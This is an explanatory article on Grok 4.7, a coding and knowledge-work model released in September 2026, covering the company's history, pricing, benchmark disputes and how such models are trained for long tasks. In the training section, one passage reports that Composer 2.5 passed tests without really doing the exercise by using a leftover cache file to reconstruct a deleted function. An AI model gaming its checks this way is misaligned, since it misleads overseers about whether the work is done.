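# Grok 4.7: SpaceXAI's September 2026 model for coding and knowledge work

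## What SpaceXAI released in September 2026

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. SpaceXAI released it on 21 September 2026, 40 days after Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI is the artificial intelligence business of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, and was called xAI until July 2026. Grok 4.7 belongs to the same family as the Grok chat assistant on Musk's social network X, but SpaceXAI aims it mainly at people who use such models for their jobs.

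Programming comes first among those jobs. The other target is knowledge work, professional work that consists mostly of documents, data and judgement, such as law or financial analysis. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a model that keeps going longer on difficult tasks, checks its own work more carefully and makes better documents and presentations than Grok 4.6. The scores SpaceXAI published with it cover software, electrical engineering, legal work and clinical reasoning, so the usual shorthand, "coding model", is a bit narrow.

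On the day of release, programmers could use Grok 4.7 in Cursor and Grok Build, both SpaceX products. Cursor was a code editor with AI help, and Grok Build was then a separate tool that programmers used by typing commands in a terminal. SpaceXAI also sold access through its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. It listed the model as also available through outside coding tools, cloud platforms and "model routers", which pass each request to one of many models.

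SpaceXAI did not name Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, or GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, among these outlets. GitHub had begun offering the earlier Grok 4.6 in Copilot on 14 August, two days after that model came out, to subscribers on plans including Pro, Business and Enterprise (GitHub, 2026). This does not establish that Copilot also offers Grok 4.7.

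### How xAI and Cursor became parts of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it with X in 2025. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired the combined company in an all-stock deal and made it a wholly owned subsidiary. SpaceX went public on the Nasdaq in June, in the largest initial public offering on record, and xAI became SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

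On 4 October Musk posted that he would change the company's new name, SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) connects the decision with President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the end of November the company was using SpaceXSI. Grok 4.7 came out between the two name changes, so its announcement uses the name SpaceXAI.

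The San Francisco startup Anysphere launched Cursor in 2023, and it became a popular AI tool for programmers. In April 2026 SpaceX disclosed that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (WTOP, 2026). SpaceX chose to buy Cursor on 16 June, about a week after its stock-market debut, and the deal closed on 14 August.

The usual figure for the purchase of Anysphere is $60 billion, the implied value of the SpaceX shares its owners received. They got 9.7142 SpaceX shares for each Anysphere share. But Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, puts the purchase price under American accounting rules at $42.5 billion, with another $23.4 billion in equity awards that depend on employees' future service.

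SpaceX bought the code editor Cursor for $60 billion partly because xAI had few business customers. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) describes this limited adoption and the job cuts and restructurings that followed, and presents the purchase as an attempt to gain ground on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models Grok is most often compared with. Cursor brought many professional programmers who already paid for AI help. It told its customers that the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and that stronger and cheaper models would follow.

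The two companies had started training models together well before the deal closed. The technology site tbreak describes July's Grok 4.5 as a joint effort, and Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the partnership could build. So by September Cursor was more than a distributor of Grok 4.7. It also ran CursorBench 4.0, the test of long coding tasks that SpaceXAI put at the top of its announcement.

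### Two products with the name Grok Build

The name Grok Build has referred to two things, depending on the date. The original was xAI's first coding agent, a program that ran in the terminal and carried out programming tasks in many steps. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) reported its launch on 14 May as an early test for paying subscribers. SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.7 in this original Grok Build in September.

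On 30 November SpaceX retired the Cursor name and renamed the editor Grok Build, the name its terminal tool already had. The terminal tool still exists as the editor's companion and keeps its own look, but according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), it now runs on Cursor's underlying agent software. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits that software with making Cursor popular. In material from September, "Cursor" refers to the editor now called Grok Build.

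The editor still offers models from other companies. Ehsan suggests that developers liked Cursor partly because it felt neutral between AI suppliers, and that the Grok name could look like an attempt to lock them in. OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but later extended that access without announcing an end date.

### What the specification means

Grok 4.7 accepts text and images and returns text. It has a context window of 500,000 tokens and four levels of reasoning effort: low, medium, high (the default) and xhigh.

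A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. "Unhelpful" might split into "un", "help" and "ful", while "the" is a single token. A common rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, and Grok 4.7's prices start at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens.

The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can consider at once. By the same rule of thumb, 500,000 tokens is about 375,000 words, or several novels. In a programming job, the window has to hold the user's instructions, every file the model has opened, the output of every command and the model's own earlier writing, so a job of several hours can fill it. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists a similar context length for the previous model, 524,288 tokens, with the same kinds of input and output.

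Long jobs also make cached input important. Cached input is input that the provider has already processed in an earlier request and bills at a lower rate. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the software has to resend the whole history at each step. If a job starts with 50,000 tokens of code and takes 30 steps, the software sends that code 30 times, for a total of 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $3 at Grok 4.7's starting price. With caching, the customer pays the full price for the code once and the reduced price the other 29 times.

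Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before and while it acts. More thinking mostly means that the model writes more text for its own use as it works toward an answer. Low effort is enough for renaming a variable, but for a fault that appears only once in a thousand runs, a user might want xhigh and accept a longer wait and a larger bill. SpaceXAI reported nearly all of Grok 4.7's scores in its main table at xhigh, with one coding test at high, so most of those scores don't quite reflect what a user gets at the default setting.

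### Training, agents and harnesses

SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.7 a new, larger base model. Companies often reuse one base model for several releases, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Models like this one are trained in stages, and the first stage produces the base model, a network that has learned to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", a base model will very likely continue with "Paris". Given a request to repair some code, it may just as well continue with more requests like it, because that is also plausible text.

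Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. With code, the scoring can be automatic. For example, the model might try fifty times to repair a faulty program. If six of the repairs pass the program's tests, training makes the model a little more likely to work the way it did in those six.

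Much of this training now prepares models to work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website's login page fails might read the error message, open the relevant file, change a line and run the page again, then try something else if the error comes back.

The model cannot do any of this alone, since it produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its context. When the model outputs a command to run the tests, the harness runs them and sends back the results. When the context window is nearly full, the harness has to drop or shorten some of the contents. Cursor had its own harness and so did the original Grok Build. SpaceXAI has another for Grok Bot, which according to Deutscher can divide complex work among several agents that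 check one another's output. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so an agent's benchmark score always reflects both the model and the harness.

### Comparing models on price, and the models in the comparison

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. Cost per task is the average cost of all the tokens a model uses on one benchmark task. For example, a hypothetical model that charges a flat $2 per million tokens and uses three million on a typical task would cost $6 per task. Another that charges a flat $4 per million but uses only one million would cost $4 per task, which is less despite its higher token price.

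SpaceXAI's main claim is that Grok 4.7 is on the price-performance frontier of CursorBench 4.0, meaning that no rival scores higher without costing more per task. Suppose one model scores 50% at $10 a task, another 45% at $5 and another 40% at $7. The first two are on the frontier, since getting the higher score means paying more. The third is not, because the 45% model scores higher and costs less. Being on the frontier is a real but fairly modest distinction, because the cheapest model in any comparison is automatically on it, however badly it scores, and so is the model with the best score, however expensive.

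Four rival models come up often in discussions of Grok 4.7. Anthropic makes Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 has by far the highest token prices in SpaceXAI's table. OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. SpaceXAI included Sol in its main table and Astra only in a separate set of charts. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* gives a rough idea of where Grok stood before September. It cites the AI startup Cognition, which had judged Grok 4.6 better than GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly behind Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, the version before 5.1.

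Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests models from many developers and publishes their scores, prices and speeds. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmark results into one number. This helps with ranking models, but strength in one kind of work can hide a large weakness in another.

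## The case for Grok 4.7 and the case against it

SpaceXAI marketed Grok 4.7 as a fast, cheap model for coding and knowledge work, and did not claim it was the most capable model on the market. Sceptical journalists saw a company still catching up. Some people who budget for these models complained that Grok 4.7 was more expensive than it looked.

### Third place, but faster and cheaper

At launch, Musk ranked his company third in agentic coding (programming by a model acting as an agent), behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but argued that speed and cost made up the difference. In a similarly modest announcement, SpaceXAI called the model "highly competitive in its class" and advertised it as "twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models".

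Musk had been making this argument since July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him describing Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus had been Anthropic's top model family until shortly before then. The next day, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that he had conceded that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. By 15 August, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.6 vs 4.7*, he was calling Fable 5 smarter overall than Grok 4.6, but Grok much faster and cheaper.

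This argument is better than it may sound, because several models can rename a function or write a routine test, and on such work a user notices the wait and the bill more than differences in ability. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described price as a decisive advantage for many users. Grok 4.5 had a low price per token and, by the company's own figures, used 4.2 times fewer tokens than Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of software tasks. The Decoder suggested that Grok 4.5 was so cheap that gaps on benchmarks might not matter much, provided these gains held up in practice.

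Grok 4.6 had some outside support. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's best. On a private test of long office tasks, Grok 4.6 finished in about 53 turns on average, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5. A turn is one round in which the model acts and then reads the result. Grok 4.7 launched at the same token price, so SpaceXAI could reasonably expect customers to assume it was a bargain too.

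The strength of this argument depends on how much a failure costs. In an invented example, a cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an expensive one costs $8 and succeeds 90% of the time. If each failure wastes $30 of a programmer's time, the total cost averages $8 per attempt for the cheap model and $11 for the expensive one. If each failure wastes $90, the averages are $20 and $17. A model that is "third but cheaper" can therefore be a good choice for small repairs and a poor one for a change to a payment system, where failures cost more.

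### Late to a frontier that kept moving

The technology site Decrypt called Grok 4.7 bigger but "late to the AI frontier party", and placed it second on the benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Musk's third-place ranking, which compared companies and covered only agentic coding. Among the four models in SpaceXAI's main table, Grok 4.7 comes second on CursorBench 4.0, behind Fable 5.1. The order might well be different if GPT-6 Astra were included.

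When Grok 4.5 came out in July, Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, had already called SpaceX "late to the party" because models for coding and agentic tasks were hardly novel. He also took the release as a sign that the company was doing more than renting out its computing capacity. Techzine considered Grok 4.5 a real answer to companies' worries about spiralling token bills and a legitimate option for large businesses, but it put Fable 5 in a tier of its own and did not count Grok among the newest generation of models.

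Sceptics could also point to Musk's forecasts for Grok 4.7. In August, according to Basenor, he said that it had "a good chance of exceeding all current models in intelligence", but gave no release date. On 2 September he said that it would arrive in ten days, and it came out on the 21st, about nine days late. That delay is not very serious, even in this industry. The model's third place is a stronger criticism, given his August forecast.

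Competing models also improved during the wait. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lead in both of its main indices, at about 40% of Fable's cost in the general index and about 60% in the index for coding agents. Grok 4.6 had been level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August, but OpenAI had now pulled ahead. Astra also weakened Grok's selling point of low cost, because customers could now get a model as strong as Fable without paying Fable's prices.

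SpaceXAI's charts put Grok 4.7 well ahead of Astra on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, so Astra was not better at everything. But those charts come from the company selling the model, and they leave out coding, where Musk conceded that Astra was ahead.

On 7 October, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's own agent product, would use an Anthropic model for some tasks, which further weakened the company's case for Grok 4.7. Musk explained that it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.7 specifically to work in Grok Bot's harness, yet 16 days after the launch it was turning to a competitor for part of the work. A defender could reply that a sensible buyer uses a cheap model for most jobs and a stronger one for the rest. That reply is consistent with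 what Musk said at launch, but anyone who makes it concedes the sceptics' main point, that a competitor has the stronger model.

### What the launch coverage praised and doubted

Some coverage was neutral. *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.7 for Coding and Knowledge Work* (Levytam, 2026) reported the CursorBench score, the new safeguards and the token prices much as the company had presented them.

SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 at half the price of comparable models, but *SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 targets coding at reduced token cost* (Daws, 2026) restated this as "half the operating cost of rival systems". The difference matters a lot because a model with half a rival's token price costs just as much to run if it uses twice as many tokens.

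Even Grok 4.7's price advantage depends on which rival it is compared with. In SpaceXAI's table, its input tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its output tokens less than a third as much. The gap with Fable 5.1 is far wider. Grok's price has stayed the same while Sol's has fallen, from the $5 and $30 per million input and output tokens that Artificial Analysis listed in August to $4 and $20 in SpaceXAI's September table.

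Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 cost less per CursorBench task than Sol or Fable 5.1, but noted that SpaceX had tested those rivals in versions that put quality ahead of cost. The gap might be smaller if the rivals used cheaper settings. She also mentioned that the test came from a company SpaceX had just bought. She wrote that Grok "handily outperformed" Fable 5.1 on the legal and chip-design tests, though it was behind GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

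### The same token price and a larger bill

Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) sums up the buyers' complaint as "budget by task, not by token". The blog cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4.7 wrote roughly double the number of tokens that Grok 4.6 needed for identical tasks. At the default reasoning effort, each task cost about 47% more. The blog also reports a comparison in which the cost roughly doubles, but part of that increase comes from running Grok 4.7 at its highest effort and Grok 4.6 at the default.

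The complaint concerns a central part of SpaceXAI's case. In July, Grok had two cost advantages, a low price per token and a low number of tokens per task. Grok 4.7 kept the low price but uses more tokens per task. According to CometAPI, Musk had forecast in late July that Grok 4.7 would instead use tokens more efficiently and run somewhat slower. SpaceXAI says that it serves the model at the same speed as Grok 4.6, but if a model writes twice as much at the same speed, the user waits twice as long for the finished work.

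In fairness, SpaceXAI trained the model to work longer and check itself more, and a customer may be happy to pay 47% more for better work. Someone who doesn't want the extra thinking can choose a lower effort setting. Grok 4.7 can also cost more to use than Grok 4.6 and still cost less than Fable 5.1, so both sides can be right. The buyers' main objection is that the unchanged price list gives the impression that the new model costs no more to use, and they have a point.

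The impression matters more when nobody has deliberately chosen the model. Digital Matters reports that GitHub Copilot offers Grok 4.7 and switches it on by default for most organisations. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Grok stays off until an administrator turns it on.

Cross (2026) makes a harsher version of the complaint in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*. The model fails more often than it succeeds on tests of the long tasks SpaceXAI built it for, so a buyer also pays for failed runs. Cross estimates that with a 19.6% success rate on legal tasks, a team should plan for roughly five runs per good result.

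The arithmetic is right if every run has the same independent chance of success, which is doubtful. A model that solves a fifth of the tasks may solve those nearly every time, so that one run is usually enough, and never solve the others, however many runs it gets. Someone also has to pick out the good result, and with legal work that may take a lawyer longer than the model took. By the same method, Fable 5.1 would need about 15 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol about 40. Cross therefore has a good argument against using any of these models unsupervised on legal work, but a much weaker one against choosing Grok.

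Cross also cites a "hallucination rate" of 29% from an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge. The rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. It counts those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know.

### First impressions, and a game from one prompt

Developers' accounts of actual work are a useful check on all this, but they go out of date quickly. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote about Grok 4.5, two versions earlier, and collected other developers' experiences, which were mixed. He found the engineering strong and called the model the first Grok he would describe as "frontier-adjacent". He found a place for it in his own work on fast, cost-sensitive, low-stakes jobs, a more modest role than the one SpaceXAI was promoting for Grok 4.7 in September, which was long, difficult tasks.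 He also advised readers to test the model on their own workload, to watch the higher prices for long inputs, and to want more published about safety. His advice applies to Grok 4.7 better than his verdict does, because the newer model has a different base model and behaves differently.

Demonstrations are less useful to a buyer. In one, a single prompt was enough for Grok 4.7 to build an open-world game, in which the player can roam freely around a large map. This shows that the model can write, without human correction along the way, a good deal of code that fits together and runs.

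The game does not show how often Grok 4.7 succeeds with such a prompt. If a model succeeds one time in ten, a person who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one success to post, and viewers don't see the failures. Making a new game is also easier than repairing existing software. There is no existing code to break, and viewers will accept thousands of different games as a success, while a repair to an accounting program has to produce the right totals. And without giving the same prompt to Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, we can't tell from the game which model is ahead.

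### Questions of fact behind the disagreement

The dispute is partly about taste, since a person may prefer a quick model to a clever one, and partly about measurable facts.

- How good is Grok 4.7 at long coding tasks? SpaceXAI's case needs it to stay close to the leaders on tests that neither it nor its rivals control, with tasks that the developers have not seen. The sceptics' case gets stronger if the gap widens as the tasks get longer.
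- Does Cursor's test favour its owner's model? In August, on the older CursorBench 3.2, Musk claimed first place for Grok 4.6 with a lead of 0.3 percentage points, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) records. If outsiders ran the tasks themselves and got the same order, that would help SpaceXAI. If Grok regularly placed higher on Cursor's test than on comparable ones, that would count against the test, although a model trained together with Cursor might also just be better at Cursor's kind of work.
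- What does an acceptable result cost, and how long does it take? The best evidence would be bills and waiting times from companies that gave several models the same work, with the failed runs and the time spent checking included. Results from a single round of testing are the next best thing. Artificial Analysis had Grok 4.6 at $0.84 per task in August, but the figure that Digital Matters relays for the same model in September is $1.86, so mixing the two rounds would make Grok 4.7 look far worse than it is.
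- Do the office and legal results carry over to paid work? Professionals who judged the documents without knowing which model wrote them could settle a good part of this. A high score would mean little if they then had to redo most of the work.
- Are the safeguards as good as SpaceXAI reports? HackerBench is the company's own test, so attacks by outside researchers would be more persuasive, in either direction.
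- Is SpaceXAI catching up? Here the sceptics need to show that rivals' new releases restore the lead each time, and SpaceXAI needs the gap to shrink from one release to the next against the best models on sale that day.

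## How the model was trained for longer work and self-checking

SpaceXAI describes the training of Grok 4.7 in one short paragraph. The company started from a new, larger base model, then ran reinforcement learning for longer and on harder tasks, with extra weight on problems that take many hours. It also trained the model to work in the Grok Bot harness. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 is better at checking its own work and managing long context, but does not explain which part of the training produced these improvements.

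The announcement does not give the model's parameter count, the length of the reinforcement learning run or the training method. SpaceXAI's sister company Cursor, which co-trained the model, refers readers to a model card on benchmarks and safeguards. Cursor has disclosed much more about Composer, its own series of coding models, which is the best available guide to how Grok may have been trained. The two companies do share techniques. According to Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*, Cursor used Composer 2.5 to develop Grok 4.5. However, this does not establish that Grok 4.7 uses any particular method from Composer.

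### The base model and its data

Musk said Grok 4.7 has 2.1 trillion parameters, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, according to The Standard. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the previous model in a "1.5T-scale" family, so by Musk's figure the new one is about 40% larger. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, which makes Grok 4.7 the first new base model since Grok 4.5.

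Grok 4.5 is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for any one token, so a 40% larger model of this kind does not necessarily need 40% more computation per token. This design may be how SpaceXAI can serve a larger model at the old speed. Composer 2 has the same design, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion, or about 3%, are active at a time. SpaceXAI's announcement does not include the number of active parameters for Grok 4.7.

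A better base model helps with long tasks because small error rates compound. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 takes an average of 110 steps per task on CursorBench 4.1, a later version of its coding test. If each step had a 1% chance of a mistake that ruined the job, only 33% of 110-step tasks would succeed. Halving the error rate would raise that to 58%. This model is crude because real agents can undo mistakes, but *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) describes the same general pattern, with performance falling as chains of reasoning get longer.

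Reinforcement learning also seems to work better on a better base model. For Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), researchers gave three versions of a smaller open model different amounts of extra training on code, then identical reinforcement learning. Versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning tended to earn more reward during it.

Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and agents work with code and tools. Grok 4.6 was trained further on anonymised data of this kind. SpaceXAI also used Grok 4.5 to write worked examples for Grok 4.6, and used models to screen out the faulty ones. In its announcement of Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI did not say how much of this approach it kept.

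In August, Musk also promised additional training on a huge store of SpaceX's own data, Axios reported. Fortune (2026) reported that he told SpaceX staff the AI would be "trained on you", and that the company had not said exactly what employee information it would use. Basenor's *Musk: SpaceX Engineering Data Will Train Grok's Next 2T Run*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, adds that the data would be added after the base model's main training and would exclude anything under American arms-export rules. SpaceXAI's announcement does not mention SpaceX data, so Musk's forecasts are poor evidence of what the finished model was trained on.

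### A coding job from first edit to summary

The rest of the training has to improve how the model handles jobs like this invented one. The owner of an online bookshop asks a coding agent to add discount codes to the site, and says they must not reduce the delivery charge. The agent searches the source code for the function that calculates the bill. Before changing it, the agent writes a test to check that a £20 book with £5 delivery comes to £23 after a 10% discount code is applied.

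The agent edits the function and runs the test, which fails with the message "expected 23.00, got 22.50". The missing 50 pence is 10% of the delivery charge, so the new code has discounted the whole bill. The agent changes the function to take off the discount before it adds delivery, and the test passes. Then the agent runs the shop's 300 older tests to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else.

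By now the code and test output have nearly filled the context window, and the shop still needs a page where the owner can create codes. The harness prompts the model for a summary, and the model lists the goal, the delivery rule, the files it has changed, the test command and the remaining work. The harness then discards most of the earlier text, and the agent starts on the new page, working from the summary.

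### How a reward reaches the early steps

The score for a long coding job comes at the end, when the finished code passes or fails hidden tests. Training has to use that score to improve even the model's first search, which may have happened hours earlier. Cursor's method for Composer 2 is a variant of GRPO, a common technique that compares several attempts at the same task.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bookshop job and two pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus that average, so the successes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. Training then applies each attempt's advantage equally to all its tokens, from the search at step one to the final edit, making tokens in successful attempts a little more likely and tokens in failed ones a little less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

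Some of those pushes are misplaced, since a successful attempt may include a pointless search. But pointless searches turn up in failed attempts too, so over many tasks the pushes on them roughly cancel, while useful steps appear more often in successful attempts and become more likely overall. This works less well for very long attempts, because each contains far more steps but still yields only one score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls the final reward a noisy signal of where an attempt went wrong. One call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the result.

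To correct such a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where it occurred, such as a list of the tools that do exist, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those improved probabilities for that turn only. The final reward still applies to the whole attempt. SpaceXAI has not said in its announcement whether it used any feedback of this kind to train Grok 4.7. Such feedback would matter a good deal for tasks that last for hours.

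Comparing attempts also means that the tasks have to get harder. If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the run. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check the result. Motwani and colleagues developed a way to train for longer reasoning by building long tasks from existing short problems alone.

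Harder automatic tasks give a model more chances to cheat. Composer 2.5 once passed the tests without really doing the exercise, by using a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function had looked like.

Cursor's results for Composer 2 suggest that a longer run of reinforcement learning may be worth the money, at least for code. During training, both the model's average score and its best score from several tries went up, so the model was also reaching solutions it had previously missed. This counts against some researchers' view that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do with enough tries.

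Tasks that take many hours also create practical problems. Developers keep updating the model while attempts are under way, so the version that produces a long attempt may differ a lot from the version that trains on it. Cursor reduces this mismatch by loading new parameters in the middle of an attempt. It also saves snapshots so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy hours of work. SpaceXAI refers to problems that "take many hours to complete" but doesn't make clear whether that is how long they take a person or the model.

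How long a model works depends on what else its developers reward. When training Composer 2, Cursor subtracted a small penalty for effort from the reward, measuring effort in tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty grew more slowly as effort increased. With simple settings chosen for illustration, Cursor's formula for the penalty becomes x/(1+x), where x is the amount of effort. Going from 1 unit to 2 then lowers the reward by 0.17, while going from 10 to 11 lowers it by less than 0.01. This trains a model to finish easy jobs quickly and work longer on hard ones. Grok 4.7's higher token use could come from a weaker penalty, but it could also come from the harder tasks or more frequent checking.

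### Whether the model really checks its work more

A coding agent checks its work by writing a test, running it, reading the output and editing again. Reinforcement learning can encourage this without any special instruction. If the model catches the 50-pence error before handing in the code, it passes the hidden tests, and training makes it more likely to run a test next time. Developers can also reward or penalise habits directly, as Cursor did when it penalised Composer 2 for making to-do lists and leaving the items unfinished.

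In the 110-step example with a 1% error rate, if checks catch and repair four out of five errors, the success rate rises from 33% to about 80%. But a test can only catch errors in what it covers. If the agent had misread the request and thought that codes should apply to delivery, it would have written a test with £22.50 as the correct result, and its wrong code would have passed.

Direct evidence about Grok is limited. Cursor gave no counts in *Introducing Grok 4.6*, but it said it had started to see more self-testing on longer runs, so self-testing was already increasing before Grok 4.7.

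The most useful outside study is *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), a benchmark built on Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for websites. It gave 12 models the same 21 tasks, three times each. From the 756 resulting records, Kryukov and Petrov counted how often each model reran the tests and how many steps it spent checking after its last edit. Neither habit predicted how many tasks a model solved.

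GLM 5.3, for example, ran the tests about 20 times per task, compared with three to six times for most models, and solved 50 of 63 tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked its work the longest after its last edit and came tenth of the 12 models, with 45 solved. Grok 4.6 came fifth with 52, but Kryukov and Petrov did not single out any of its checking habits.

This is evidence against treating more checking as proof of better work, but it is weaker evidence about Grok 4.7's training. The study compares different models, so it doesn't show whether one model would do better if it checked more. Its tasks were also short. In a later edition, on 2 September, Kryukov and Petrov gave median times of 5.4 minutes per run for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.7 for Claude Opus 5. Checking is more useful in a job of several hours, because an early mistake has much more time to do damage.

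The September edition came out 19 days before Grok 4.7, so it covered Grok 4.6 but not 4.7. The best models were close to passing every task. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* says the benchmark now includes multi-step work in new and existing applications, which is closer to what SpaceXAI trained for. Kryukov and Petrov have published every command and edit from their first two rounds, so a fair test of SpaceXAI's claim would be relatively simple. It would run Grok 4.6 and 4.7 on the same long tasks at the same effort, then count the checks and the errors they catch.

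### Keeping the thread when the context fills up

Grok 4.7 has a context window of 500,000 tokens, but Cursor's standard setting is 256,000, and the full window is a separate long-context option. A job of several hours can exceed either limit. Harnesses usually handle this with compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. Some drop the oldest text, and others have a model summarise it. Both methods can lose a detail that matters later, such as the bookshop's rule about delivery.

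Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how Cursor trains its models to write better summaries:

1. The model works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness inserts a request for a summary.
3. The model thinks about what to keep, then writes the summary.
4. The model continues from the summary, along with its plan and a list of remaining tasks.

The cycle can repeat many times in one job, and the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out the delivery rule and the new page then discounts the wrong amount, the hidden tests fail and training makes that kind of summary less likely. The method also lets a model learn from attempts much longer than its context window.

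Cassano and Rush compared these trained summaries with those from a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long. The prompt produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarise, wrote about 1,000 tokens, and halved the errors caused by compaction. They tested this with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, far below Grok 4.7's context window, so the gain could well be smaller for a model that has to summarise less often.

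In one test, an early version of Composer took 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. At one point it summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary noted that the expected image file had never appeared, that the program kept ending in an error routine, and that too little memory might be the cause. Without those notes, the agent might have spent hours rediscovering the same facts.

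SpaceXAI's phrase "managing longer context" could refer to summaries like these. It could also mean that Grok 4.7 is better at finding a detail among hundreds of thousands of tokens still in its context window. The announcement does not distinguish between these two skills.

### Training inside Grok Bot

Harnesses differ in how they require a model to call tools. One may require an edit as a line number and new text, while another requires an exact copy of the old text first. A model trained only on the first format will make some invalid calls in the second, and each invalid call wastes a step. Training in the harness the model will be used in teaches it which tools exist, how to call them and what their error messages mean. Cursor therefore trained Composer 2 in the same harness its customers use, with the tools connected to a copy of the product's systems.

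Composer 2's results suggest how much this can matter. Cursor trained it from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Kimi scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, although Moonshot had reported 73.0%. Composer 2 scored 73.7% in Cursor's harness. That is 8.6 points above Kimi's score in the same harness but only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reported, so much of the gain may have come from adapting to the harness. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a terminal, Composer 2 beat both of Kimi's scores by more than ten points, which is harder to explain that way.

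Rivals' models show a similar effect. According to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored below Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on an outside coding index when those two models ran in their makers' harnesses, but above them when both ran in Cursor's harness.

Grok Bot is a different environment from a code editor. The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* describes groups of agents that run on their own machines, sign into apps and websites, and keep context between tasks. A model trained in this harness should be better at tasks such as finishing a spreadsheet that another agent started. SpaceXAI claims that this training improved conversation and general knowledge work, but does not claim that it improved coding. Customers who use Grok 4.7 through other companies' harnesses may benefit less.

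### Which change made the difference

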